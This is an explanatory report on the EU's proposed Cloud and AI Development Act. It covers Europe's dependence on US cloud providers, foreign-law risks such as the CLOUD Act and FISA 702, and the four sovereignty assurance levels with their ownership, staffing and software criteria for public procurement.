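# Rules favouring EU-based cloud and AI providers in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

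## Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers and the Commission's case for acting

The Cloud and AI Development Act is a draft law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 3 June 2026. Its most disputed part concerns the cloud services that public bodies buy. A service could earn one of four grades, called assurance levels, for how well it is protected from control by a country outside the EU. Public buyers would have to choose a service with a high enough grade for the work. Companies under American control would find the upper grades hard to reach. Other parts of the proposal would shorten permit procedures for data centres, support AI research and encourage public bodies to use open-source software.

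The Commission drafts EU laws but cannot pass them. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* summary states that this proposal follows the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and the Council decide on an equal footing. Voters elect Parliament's members directly, while the Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. Each institution settles its own amendments, then negotiators from both work out a common text with the Commission, and both institutions vote on it. The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state once it takes effect. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026.

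### What a cloud service is and why AI needs one

Cloud customers use a provider's computers over a network and take as much capacity as they need, instead of buying, housing and cooling their own servers and replacing them every few years. The European Parliamentary Research Service follows the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in dividing cloud services into infrastructure, platforms and applications. Infrastructure customers rent processing power, storage or network capacity and install an operating system on it. Platforms add tools for customers to build and run their own programs. Applications are finished software, such as an office suite or a videoconferencing service.

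The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) borrows its legal definition of a cloud service from NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive. The definition covers remote, on-demand access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", where "elastic" means that a customer's share of the machines can grow and shrink with demand. One of the proposal's recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles) adds that remote use of a hosted AI system also counts as a cloud service, although the AI system itself and its underlying model do not. A tax office that sends questions to a chatbot on a provider's servers is therefore buying a cloud service.

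AI developers and users often rely on the cloud both to train models and to run them. Training a large language model, such as those behind chatbots, takes high-performance computing on a scale that few organisations own, so many developers rent it. Running a trained model takes less computing power. A small model will run on an ordinary computer, but a large one needs powerful servers, which a company can buy or rent by the hour. According to the Parliament's researchers, companies without access to the cloud would have to invest in their own machines, at high cost and with less flexibility. The companies that control the large clouds therefore have some control over who can build and use AI, and on what terms.

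### How dependent Europe is

European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about that level since. Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google (the "hyperscalers"), together hold 70%. These figures appear to come from *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%*, a release published on 24 July 2025 by the US market-research firm Synergy Research Group. The European Commission uses the same series in the proposal but says the three firms control "over 70%".

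By Synergy's count, European providers' cloud revenues in Europe more than tripled between 2017 and 2024. But the market grew sixfold in that period, to €61 billion, and American providers took most of the increase.

Estimates of these market shares vary. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers Continue to Grow but Still Lose Market Share* (2022) put the three American providers at 72% and reported that European providers' share had fallen from 27% to 13%. *Technical is political* (2025), from the EU Institute for Security Studies, an EU agency that advises on foreign policy, drew on several data sets and put the three at 65% in 2024. Synergy's figures also cover more than the EU. heise online's *European cloud market grows*, a German report on Synergy's 2025 release, lists the United Kingdom among the largest markets in the data. The three therefore hold roughly two-thirds to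 70% of a European market that is wider than the EU. European providers are still in a weak position, but the sources do not firmly support the claim that the three hold "over 70%" of the EU market.

Synergy's revenue figures cover infrastructure, platforms and privately hosted clouds, but exclude most application software. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), which accompanies the proposal, credits European firms with an important role in some kinds of business software. SAP alone had almost half the market for travel-and-expense programs in 2023. But non-EU companies dominate office software, which nearly every public employee uses.

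There is less data on the public sector, the proposal's main target. The impact assessment cites the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examined 1,588 cloud services in Dutch central government and found that more than half came from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Finland's State Treasury uses Oracle and Microsoft, and the Dutch tax office uses Microsoft. These examples come from a few countries and don't provide an EU-wide figure.

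The European Commission attributes much of the three companies' lead in cloud services to US government support. Amazon set up its cloud business in 2002, and in 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency gave it a $600 million contract. The intelligence services and the Department of Defense later awarded larger contracts to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. This early public money gave the companies steady revenue and made them build unusually secure services, which they then brought to Europe just as demand there was starting. Between 2014 and 2025, the share of EU enterprises buying cloud services rose from 18% to 53%.

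Size then gave the largest providers much of their advantage. A data centre costs a great deal before it earns anything, and a company with many customers can spread that cost. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, while OVHcloud, a large French provider, made capital investments of €361 million in its entire 2025 financial year. Customers also like to buy all their services from one provider, and leaving is expensive because providers have charged fees for taking data out, programs come to depend on one company's formats, and staff train on one company's tools. European providers mostly responded by reselling American services, specialising, or focusing on their home markets. Aruba, Italy's leading provider, has nearly 90% of its customers in Italy.

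The Commission reasons that if government contracts built the American industry, European government contracts might help build a European one. It admits that analysts disagree about whether European providers lose public contracts because they are small or stay small because they lose public contracts. It also reports that only 0.34% of the public contract awards in the EU's tender database in 2024 concerned cloud and AI computing. This figure is based on the number of notices, not their value, but it suggests how little the public sector has so far used its buying power. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission wants European firms to hold 30% of the market by 2035.

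### The argument from foreign control

The buying rules rest on an argument about who can give orders to a provider. Market share alone would instead make a case for industrial policy. Any company has to obey the government that has power over it, and a contract with a customer in Lisbon or Warsaw cannot release a provider from a binding order of its home state. When three providers under the same government serve most of a continent, one order can affect many customers. Moving to another provider takes months or years, so a customer who learns of the order cannot leave in time to avoid it.

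The European Commission sees three dangers in this dependence. A foreign authority might obtain European data, a decision taken abroad might stop or degrade a service, and a foreign government might use the dependence as political or economic leverage. The recitals list many forms these dangers could take, including espionage, sabotage, embargoes, sanctions and monopoly pricing, and describe them together as a threat to "public order". The Commission relies on that phrase as legal grounds for limiting foreign bidders in public tenders.

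Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, as saying at the launch that the aim was to ensure that "no one has the possibility of activating a 'kill switch'". She added that the US CLOUD Act makes it difficult for American companies to reach level 3. The act lets American authorities demand data, but it does not give them the power to turn off a service. They would look to sanctions or export controls for that. Safeguards against data demands may therefore do nothing to prevent a shutdown, and vice versa.

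### Which US laws reach European data

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) of 2018 lets American law-enforcement authorities make a provider hand over a customer's communications and related records for a criminal investigation, wherever the data is stored, including in Europe. The authorities first need valid legal process. For the contents of messages, that includes a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause, a fairly demanding standard of suspicion.

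The US CLOUD Act applies to cloud providers over which American courts have jurisdiction. The European Commission explains in a footnote to its impact assessment that this includes any provider that is established in the United States or has a sufficient presence there. The Act therefore covers Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the Commission regards data held by their European subsidiaries as potentially exposed too. It could also cover a European provider that does enough business in America. Foreign ownership is a reasonable sign of exposure to the Act, but it is not the legal test, so a rule based on ownership will not match the Act's reach exactly.

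Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA 702) allows US intelligence agencies to gather foreign intelligence by surveilling non-Americans outside the United States. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence issue directives to American providers of electronic communication services, which must comply. A special court reviews the programme's general rules and procedures, but no judge approves a warrant for each target. The Commission describes the surveillance as including bulk collection. American officials reject that term, saying every search starts from a particular person's identifier, such as an email address. This distinction gives a European ministry limited reassurance, because a foreign official can be a lawful target without being suspected of a crime.

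Under both laws, the order goes to the provider. European courts and data-protection authorities do not have to be involved, and the customer may never learn of it. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate committee under oath that Microsoft could not guarantee that French data would never pass to the American authorities without French authorisation. The Commission emphasises this answer but omits his statement that such a transfer had never yet happened.

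The legal power is real, and the company most concerned concedes in its testimony that it cannot promise immunity. The case is weaker in that the testimony shows what could happen but not how often it does. A government that keeps police files or defence plans in the cloud may reasonably care more about the possibility than the frequency. The possibility matters less for a municipal library's booking system, and the Commission accepts in the recitals that most public services would not need the highest levels.

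### The prosecutor's email account

The European Commission says the risk of interrupted service has already "materialised", citing a "suspension of service provision" to the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order that allowed sanctions on the court, and the American government placed the prosecutor, Karim Khan, on the sanctions list. American companies may not provide services to a person on that list without a licence. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

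Microsoft gives a different account. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the Court. Microsoft also said that it had been in contact with the Court since February, throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official from its services. It is unclear from this wording whether Microsoft or the Court's own administrators disconnected the official.

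The International Criminal Court kept its Microsoft services, but one official, whom Washington had sanctioned by name, lost his. That is enough to support the Commission's basic point that a decision in Washington can end a digital service in The Hague even when the user's employer wants it to continue. Cutting off a whole ministry or country would require a much broader political act, and nobody has seen one directed at an EU state. Estimates of how likely that is depend on judgements about the future of transatlantic relations, on which cloud experts have no special authority.

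The Commission's other example is the planned takeover of Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider, by Kyndryl, an American IT company. Solvinity helps to run the system that 16.5 million people use to identify themselves to the tax authority and other government departments. The Commission estimates that a foreign order affecting Kyndryl's services could cause problems for 90% of Dutch citizens. Unlike the Khan episode, this case shows that a public body can choose a domestic supplier and end up with a foreign one after a sale, so control depends on who owns the provider over time, not only when the contract is signed.

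### Coercion, prices and a divided market

Coercion is the hardest of the three dangers to document, because a threat can work without being carried out. A government that could cut off another's cloud services has leverage in any dispute over tariffs, defence or the regulation of technology companies. It may never need to mention this power, because European governments might give way in advance. The argument is coherent but almost impossible to test from outside.

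The European Commission cites the price increases that followed Broadcom's purchase of VMware as evidence of economic harm. Broadcom is an American chip and software company, and VMware's software lets one physical machine do the work of many. Users reported increases of 800% to 1,500%, and few European alternatives existed. The Commission also cites an Amazon outage and the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike as failures that hit several critical services at once. But these examples show the risk of relying on too few suppliers. Broadcom raised its prices for commercial reasons, and a European company with the same hold on its customers could have done so too. The examples support spreading purchases over several providers, which the Commission asks public buyers to consider in a recital, though as an option that depends on the circumstances.

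The Commission's case also concerns the single market, in which goods and services should cross EU borders freely. The Commission counts 21 member states with their own cloud policies. Several have their own security certificates, some with sovereignty conditions, so a provider may have to be certified again in each country. A very large company can absorb that expense, but a small one often stays in its home market, as most European providers do. The Draghi report, a 2024 study of EU competitiveness, found that differing procurement rules favour larger companies, "which are often non-EU based". On this reasoning, national rules meant to protect sovereignty have helped large non-EU providers.

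The single-market argument also supports the proposal's legal basis. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the EU has no general power to decide whose cloud a government may use. The European Commission therefore relies on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the single market works, and Article 173, which lets it support industrial competitiveness. The legal case for the buying rules would be weaker if national rules on sovereign clouds did not differ or did not harm trade.

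### Earlier attempts to define a sovereign cloud

France acted first, with SecNumCloud, a certificate from the French cybersecurity agency that began as a test of technical security. In 2022 the agency added protection from non-European law, including limits on ownership. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together no more than 39%. According to the European Commission, France requires SecNumCloud services for sensitive data, and the providers are either wholly European or joint ventures between European companies and American cloud firms. In these ventures, the European companies own and run the service and the American firms supply the technology. The Commission calls the certificate's adoption "rather low", but SecNumCloud showed that a government could define "sovereign" as a list of conditions that an auditor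 can check.

An attempt to introduce similar rules across the EU failed. ENISA has been working since 2019 on EUCS, a European certificate for the security of cloud services. France and some allies wanted its highest grade to include conditions like those of SecNumCloud, requiring providers to have their headquarters in the EU and be free of control from outside it. This requirement divided industry and governments, according to a 2025 brief by the EU's security institute. In July 2022 a group of countries including Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland and the Netherlands objected. They wanted a political debate before such conditions entered a technical scheme, and feared higher costs, less choice and trouble with trading partners. A 2024 draft dropped the ownership conditions, which angered several European cloud and telecoms companies. The Commission had still not adopted EUCS when it published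 its proposal in June 2026.

Part of the dispute over EUCS was about procedure. The Commission could have adopted the scheme through an implementing regulation, which does not go through the full legislative process in Parliament and the Council. Opponents could fairly argue that a choice with such consequences for trade and foreign policy needed a proper vote. The Commission now in effect agrees, writing that certification suits technical criteria and is "not suited" to sovereignty concerns that go beyond them. Under the new proposal, work on EUCS will therefore resume as a question of security, while conditions on foreign control go into a law that elected politicians can amend.

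In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and former Italian prime minister, delivered a report on competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He argued that Europe should keep a presence in areas where sovereignty matters, such as security and encryption, and build more computing capacity at home, though he did not think it could replace the hyperscalers in every area. The European Parliamentary Research Service traces the recommendation for a cloud and AI act to his report. In a 2025 report, Parliament asked the Commission to define "sovereign cloud" and say where the term should apply.

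The Commission then tested a definition of sovereignty in its own purchasing. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 accompanied a tender, worth up to €180 million, for cloud services to EU institutions. Bidders were graded from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including exposure to foreign law, control of the supply chain and environmental sustainability, and the grades were combined into a weighted score. The framework did not bind other purchasers, but it shifted the discussion from classing services as either sovereign or foreign to grading how sovereign they are, an approach the proposal keeps.

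In Council conclusions of 5 December 2025, the member states called for the coming act to contain common criteria for sovereign cloud services. This was a notable but limited change after the EUCS dispute. The governments mentioned the effects of foreign laws in connection with "highly critical use cases", and they left the criteria themselves open, including how to treat ownership. The proposal goes further, since it would also set a minimum grade for all cloud services that public bodies buy.

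### Who supports the proposal, and why

In March 2026, before the Commission had published anything, 25 chief executives of European cloud firms asked for rules on ownership and "effective control" like those of the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research. The trade association CISPE coordinated the appeal, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). European cloud firms have the most direct interest in such rules, which would shield them from much foreign competition for public contracts. The Commission has described a more modest aim. In April a senior official told the news service MLex that the intention was to make sovereignty measurable, not to exclude companies (Bertuzzi, *EU cloud law faces strong lobbying despite momentum, senior official says*, 2026). The official also described strong lobbying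 against the plan, some of it from within the Commission.

Providers also gave reasons for supporting the rules that have less to do with protection from foreign competitors. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026), they welcome an audit valid in every member state, which would replace repeated national checks. They expect it to end "sovereign-washing", their term for marketing a service as sovereign without showing that it is. American companies have sold "sovereign" versions of their clouds in Europe for some time, and buyers have no common standard for judging them. Smaller firms favour joint purchasing and a shared marketplace where customers could find them.

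According to the Commission's summary, public bodies favour clear guidance on how to keep data confidential and services running in highly critical cases. Many of them cannot easily make these decisions alone, since a town or a hospital can seldom analyse American surveillance law or a provider's chain of shareholders. They also like a plan to share idle computing capacity among administrations. The Commission does not say in the summary how many public bodies hold these views. Its 2025 public consultation received 436 responses from all kinds of participants, before the text of the proposal was available.

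Bitkom, the German digital industry association, has both American and German cloud companies among its members. In *Cloud AI Development Act*, it calls the proposal an important step for competitiveness and sovereignty, but asks for objective and verifiable criteria and for openness to "trusted partners". Members of the European Parliament also backed the general aim in November 2026, arguing that the act should give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its own industry compete, as reported in Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

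Supporters of the proposal want different things from it. A cloud company that hopes for protected demand will look first at the rules on who may own a provider, while a hospital may be content with a reliable label and a wide choice of suppliers that carry it. Providers from outside the EU have repeatedly told the Commission that they want the European market, including public contracts, to stay open.

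## The four assurance levels and what each requires

The proposal is based on the idea of sovereignty but does not define it. Szczepanski (2026), in *72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions*, counted 72 uses of "sovereign" or "sovereignty" in the proposal's 129 pages. The legal definitions in Article 2 include "hardware" and "AI agent", but not "sovereignty".

In one recital, the European Commission writes that the EU and its member states must be able to "retain control over infrastructure, data, assets and technology systems" under their own jurisdiction. In another, it describes the aim of levels 1 to 3 as a "capacity to act autonomously where necessary" while the EU stays engaged with its international partners. A government that must control its infrastructure would avoid foreign owners altogether, but one that must be able to act alone could accept a foreign supplier if it could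 replace that supplier in time.

Annex II of the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists the conditions for each assurance level. These conditions are, in effect, the working definition of how sovereign a service is. As with SecNumCloud, whoever writes the conditions decides what sovereignty means, and an auditor can then check whether a service meets them.

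After adoption, the Commission would largely decide the criteria for each level. Article 16 would let it amend Annex II by delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block but not rewrite, and would require it to review the annex at least every 18 months. A provider that reorganised itself to reach level 3 could therefore face different conditions a few years later. The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the non-essential elements of a law, and a condition on foreign ownership is arguably essential. The proposal does not distinguish between essential and non-essential criteria.

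### How the criteria fit together

Level 1 has seven criteria and each of the other levels has eleven. A service must meet every criterion for its level, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Article 20 also requires it to meet every criterion of the levels below. This closes some apparent gaps. For instance, the level 4 data rule applies only to data that a risk assessment has identified as sensitive, but the broader level 3 rule still covers the rest.

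Many of the criteria also apply to subcontractors, defined as companies that contract directly with the provider and help deliver the service. At levels 3 and 4, the definition covers only subcontractors that may need access to classified or sensitive information. The stricter rules on ownership and citizenship therefore do not apply to every company that helps run a level 3 service, although the level 2 rules still do.

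| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Establishment** | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| **Data location** | In the EU, unless the public body explicitly requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | In the EU without exception for sensitive data; as level 1 for the rest |
| **Staff** | No general rule; outsourced support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | In the EU; EU citizens available if the public body requires them | EU citizens working in the EU, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
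| **Ownership** | Foreign control allowed, subject to a guarantee on the reporting of software flaws | Foreign control allowed, with safeguards | No foreign control, except from an associated third country | No foreign control |
| **Cybersecurity certificate** | None; "state-of-the-art" standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |
| **Software** | No separate rule | List of components; source code audits and a migration plan for foreign software | As level 2 | As level 3, and no effective foreign control over components |

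### Level 1: a presence in the EU

A level 1 provider must have a company in the EU, which can be a subsidiary of a foreign group. The provider and its subcontractors must keep their infrastructure and the customers' data in the EU. The data rule covers metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, and telemetry, the measurements that software sends back to its maker about how people use it. A public body can waive the location rules only by explicitly requiring something else. An embassy might do so to have a server near its staff.

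A provider may still outsource technical support to a company outside the EU if it can trace and govern what that company does and keeps its own operational autonomy. The criteria don't make clear whether a customer's data leaves the EU when an engineer in Seattle views it on a screen. The remaining duties are to follow state-of-the-art cybersecurity standards and to disclose and supervise subcontractors.

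The European Commission's impact assessment says that American hyperscalers should generally qualify for level 1, because they already sell services that run entirely from European data centres, including the backups. Lawyers at Covington, writing on the firm's blog Inside Global Tech, call level 1 a "substantial set of obligations". Both views can be right, because the work required depends on what a supplier already has in Europe. Amazon and Microsoft have already paid for data centres there, but a small Canadian software company that serves all its customers from Toronto would have to set up a European company and move its European public-sector customers onto servers in Europe. Level 1 may therefore be a bigger obstacle for small foreign suppliers than for the companies whose dominance prompted the proposal.

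### The clause on unexploited software flaws

One level 1 criterion has little to do with location. A provider under foreign control must guarantee that no law or practice of the controlling country requires it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities there before anyone is known to have exploited them. Independent sources must support the guarantee. ComplexDiscovery's *Europe's draft cloud rule would put vendor ownership in the audit file* calls this criterion "stranger" than the others.

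The clause exists because a vulnerability is valuable while it is secret. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to break in. Until the maker fixes it, anyone who knows about it may be able to get into every system that runs the program. A government that receives early reports can warn its citizens, but its intelligence services can also use the flaw against foreign systems before it is fixed.

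The Commission names no country in the clause, but it applies most clearly to China. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report a newly discovered vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. A Chinese cloud company that writes its own software would have this duty, so it could not honestly give the guarantee.

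The company might argue that the Chinese rules apply only to companies in China, while the clause concerns duties on "the cloud computing service provider", and the applicant for level 1 would be a subsidiary in, for example, Germany. A national authority would probably reject this argument, since the parent company would be reporting flaws in the same software from China. But the wording does not rule the argument out, and a clearer text would cover duties on the whole corporate group.

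The clause does not appear to exclude American companies from level 1. The CLOUD Act and FISA 702 concern customers' data and communications, not flaws in software. The Commission also expects the hyperscalers to reach level 1, which it could not do if it thought American law triggered the clause.

The EU has its own reporting duty, which helps to explain what the clause allows. LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects* describes how the duty applies to organisations that look after open-source projects under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Since 11 September 2026, these organisations have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability, and a formal notification within 72 hours. A country with the same law would pass the test, because companies there would report only after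 exploitation had begun.

The Commission words this test in two ways. Annex II refers to vulnerabilities not yet "known to have been exploited", while the impact assessment refers to those not yet "publicly discovered". Many flaws become public long before anyone exploits them, if anyone ever does. A country that required companies to report published but unexploited flaws would pass the test in the impact assessment but fail the one in the annex, which alone would have legal force.

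The clause is also narrower than its purpose suggests, because it depends on who controls the provider, not on who wrote the software. A European-owned provider could run Chinese software at level 1 without giving any guarantee, even if the software's supplier reported every flaw to Beijing. ComplexDiscovery points out that auditors would examine ownership only from level 2 upwards. At level 1, the provider would assess for itself whether it was under foreign control and therefore owed the guarantee.

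### Level 2: foreign owners with safeguards

Level 2 is the highest level that an American-controlled company could reach without a special decision by the Commission. Most location rules become stricter. Subcontractors must also have their legal base in the EU, staff must work there, and technical support must start and finish there. The public body can still allow data to leave the EU, but it can no longer waive the rule on infrastructure. It may also require staff to be EU citizens and to undergo extra screening. The provider must not let customer-generated data be used to train AI systems operated from outside the EU.

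A provider or subcontractor under foreign control must also show that it has taken legal, technical and organisational measures to secure four outcomes:

- The foreign owner does not use its control to restrict delivery of the service, or to limit the infrastructure, staff and capabilities that the service needs.
- No third country, and no company based in one, can gain access to customer data.
- No third country, and no company based in one, can interrupt the service or reduce its quality.
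- The foreign owner does not use its control to make the provider apply foreign sanctions, embargoes or similar measures, unless EU or national law regards them as legitimate.

The condition on sanctions covers situations like that of the prosecutor Karim Khan. A level 2 provider with an American parent would have to show that the parent could not make it close the account of an official whom only the United States had sanctioned.

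Annex III lists the evidence that auditors should request. It should show that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for customer data, even encrypted data, or with a request to disrupt the service. A promise to fight such requests in court would therefore not be enough. The provider should also keep a record of every request, inform the public body and confirm that it has refused.

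European-owned companies have a related duty if they operate abroad. A French provider with an American subsidiary, for example, must separate the two legally, technically and organisationally. Under Annex III, the subsidiary should have no administrator accounts on the European systems and no authority to instruct European staff to disclose data. The European Commission's proposed rules therefore also cover European-owned providers exposed to the CLOUD Act.

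#### What providers must know about their software

All level 2 providers, whoever owns them, must give the auditor a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. Modern software contains many components that other people wrote, and a provider that doesn't know which components it runs cannot tell which country's companies could alter them. The auditor should also receive information on who designs and maintains each piece of software, where they do so, and which jurisdiction governs its updates.

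A provider that uses software from a company outside the EU has three further duties. It must block any remote feature that could materially disrupt or tamper with the system, including through an update. It must have an independent expert audit the security-relevant components by reading their source code. And it must have a documented plan for moving to other software if the supplier fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions.

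Under Annex III, the provider's migration plan should identify at least one alternative, or a solution that preserves minimal functions if no equivalent exists, and the provider should test it. That could be costly for a large office suite, whose parts depend on one another. But this is the most direct protection against a shutdown among the software duties, because it prepares for one. An audit can show that a program contained no hidden switch when it was inspected, but updates could still stop after an export ban.

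The provider must also guard against harmful remote features in open-source software. Annex III adds that the provider should apply updates promptly, watch for abandoned projects and identify alternatives.

#### The missing certificate

Level 2 also requires a European cybersecurity certificate with the grade "substantial", which the EU's Cybersecurity Act places between "basic" and "high". The certificate would be issued under EUCS, but providers would use national certificates until the Commission adopts that scheme. If there is no national scheme either, they would have to show that they meet "the highest cybersecurity standards" under EU law.

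Under this interim arrangement, providers in different countries could reach the same level after different security tests, although the Commission wants a single standard. In countries without a scheme, providers would also face the same security test at levels 2, 3 and 4, because the fallback is identical. Much of the framework's technical side therefore depends on finishing EUCS.

### Level 3: European owners and European staff

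At level 3, neither the provider nor its relevant subcontractors may be under foreign control. The only exception is for companies from an associated third country, which would need the European Commission's prior approval and would still have to secure the four outcomes required at level 2. In its impact assessment, the Commission says that under the ordinary rule, a provider whose parent company is headquartered outside the EU would not qualify.

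Staff must be EU citizens, and those who handle classified information may need security clearance from a member state. Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) treats this as a general requirement for personnel involved in the service. Annex III suggests these could include anyone with physical or remote access to the systems, customer support workers, and the managers who control the company. An Indian, Swiss or British engineer who had lived in Munich for fifteen years could not administer a level 3 service without first becoming a citizen of a member state.

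The justification is presumably that a foreign state can pressure its citizens wherever they live. But the rule is a rough measure of that risk, since it excludes a long-term resident with no remaining ties abroad and admits a dual national whose family lives under a hostile government. Security screening would address the risk more directly, though it would cost more per employee.

The text is also inconsistent about support staff. A separate criterion requires only that they be "Union residents", while the impact assessment requires citizenship for support as well. If support staff count as personnel, as Annex III suggests, the residence rule adds nothing. If they do not, non-citizens living in the EU could handle a ministry's support calls but not maintain its servers.

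Level 3, like level 2, allows foreign-made software if it is audited, its remote features are blocked and there is a migration plan. Annex III adds only that a foreign supplier should not impose unjustified licensing restrictions. A European-owned company with European staff could therefore reach level 3 while running an American company's software.

Annex III and the Commission's impact assessment point to different levels for joint ventures between European companies and American cloud firms. The impact assessment places them at level 2, even though it describes them as generally majority-owned by EU companies and operated by EU staff, with the European partner in charge of the security layer. According to a note in Annex III, joint ventures with foreign companies "can qualify for this level". The note does not name the level, but it directly follows evidence that concerns level 3. On the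 criteria alone, a joint venture could reach level 3 if the American partner did not control it. Companies with large investments in these ventures will want legislators to settle the question.

### Level 4: control over the software

The largest change at Level 4 concerns software, but the level also removes the exception for associated countries. The certificate must have the grade "high", which is meant to indicate resistance to attackers with significant skills and resources. Public bodies can no longer allow sensitive data to leave the EU.

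A level 4 provider must show that no third country, and no company based in one, has "effective control" over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of its software components. Effective control includes the ability to materially influence a component's technical development, maintenance priorities, security fixes and long-term future. A level 3 provider must be able to inspect and replace foreign software, while level 4 in practice requires that a European organisation be able to decide what happens to the software.

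Ordinary commercial software from an American company would fail this test because the supplier writes the updates, decides which flaws to fix first and can discontinue the product. It would fail even if a European company held the licence, ran the servers and had read all the code. A provider might still qualify if it bought the source code with a permanent right to change it, and then maintained its own version. It would need enough programmers to do the supplier's job, and its version would gradually diverge from the supplier's.

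It is unclear how many components the rule covers. The audits at levels 2 and 3 apply to "security-relevant" components, but the level 4 criterion has no such limit. Covington's lawyers on Inside Global Tech read it as covering all software components, and Lawfare's summary refers to components and products in general. The Commission's impact assessment also sets no limit, requiring that no foreign entity have "excessive control over the software lifecycle" and that an EU company have effective control of the code. A cloud service may contain thousands of components, including minor ones that format dates or compress files. A strict reading would require the provider to investigate who directs each one.

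#### Open-source code maintained abroad

Open-source software makes the test harder to apply, because owning, using and directing the code are separate. A European provider can copy an open-source program and change it without permission, and no American company can withdraw the licence on political grounds. But a fairly small group of maintainers usually decides which changes enter the official version. They may work for American companies, or the project may belong to a foundation in the United States, as many of the most widely used projects do.

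On one reading of level 4, the control test applies to the official open-source project. If an American foundation or employer can materially influence the project's direction and security fixes, a foreign entity has effective control and the component fails. Few European clouds could reach level 4 on this reading, because many rely on such projects for their operating systems and server management. Annex III gives the reading some support. It recommends that providers notify the public body if open-source software comes under the control of a company "or foundation established in a third country", which shows that the Commission regards foreign foundations as possible controllers.

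On the other reading, the provider's own copy is what counts. A company that can maintain its own version, known as a fork, does not depend on decisions made abroad, because it can stop following the official project when that no longer suits it. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since the danger is a foreign decision that Europeans cannot escape. It would still require proof that the provider, or another European organisation, has programmers who know the code well enough to take over, because the legal right to fork a complex database is of little use without them.

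SUSE, a European company that sells open-source infrastructure software, argues in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that such software is "structurally positioned" to meet the Commission's standard in a way that proprietary products are not, because customers can inspect every component and see every dependency. The argument is strong when applied to the bill of materials and the source code audits at levels 2 and 3. It is weaker for level 4, because being able to read a program does not give anyone influence over its development. SUSE would also gain if public buyers accepted the argument.

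The Commission believes that level 4 is attainable. It writes that "some emerging EU offerings" promise full control over the software supply chain, "at least for some type of cloud services". Level 4 services may appear first for simple infrastructure, because storage or basic computing power needs less software than a complete office suite.

### Hardware is outside the criteria

Annex II excludes hardware, so the manufacturer's nationality does not affect the grade. A provider can reach any level, including level 4, with American processors in servers assembled in Asia. The equipment must still be located in the EU, because the location rules cover infrastructure and assets. The Commission addresses risky hardware suppliers in a separate proposal to revise the Cybersecurity Act.

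Firmware, the code built into a device that starts it and controls its basic functions, complicates this division. Manufacturers update it much as they do other programs. The proposal takes its definition of software from the Cyber Resilience Act, which refers to computer code, so firmware seems to count as software. Annex III also recommends that auditors check how providers manage changes to firmware.

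If the level 4 rule also covered firmware, almost no service could comply, because foreign chip and server manufacturers control the firmware in their products. The Commission expects some services to reach level 4, which implies that it sees firmware as part of the hardware, at least for this purpose. An explicit sentence in Annex II would settle this.

### One email service from three suppliers

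Suppose a ministry wants email, calendars and a spam filter for 5,000 employees. Three companies offer services that look the same to the employees, and all three use data centres in the EU.

A bidder that is an American company's EU subsidiary could probably reach level 1 with little change to its existing service. It would have to keep telemetry as well as messages in the EU, and could continue to use outside support if it supervised that work properly.

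For level 2, the subsidiary would have to move all support for the ministry to the EU and prevent its parent company from reading the ministry's mail or shutting it off. Because the parent supplies the foreign software, the software rules would also require the subsidiary to have an independent audit of the parent's code and a tested plan for running the ministry's mailboxes on another product if the US government restricted exports. The subsidiary could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States as an associated country, and even then it could not reach level 4.

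For an EU company reselling American software, the result depends on what the company does. If it only handled sales and invoices while the American firm's European subsidiary ran the mailboxes, that subsidiary would be a subcontractor under foreign control with access to the ministry's correspondence. The service could reach level 2 only if the subcontractor secured the four outcomes, and it could not reach level 3.

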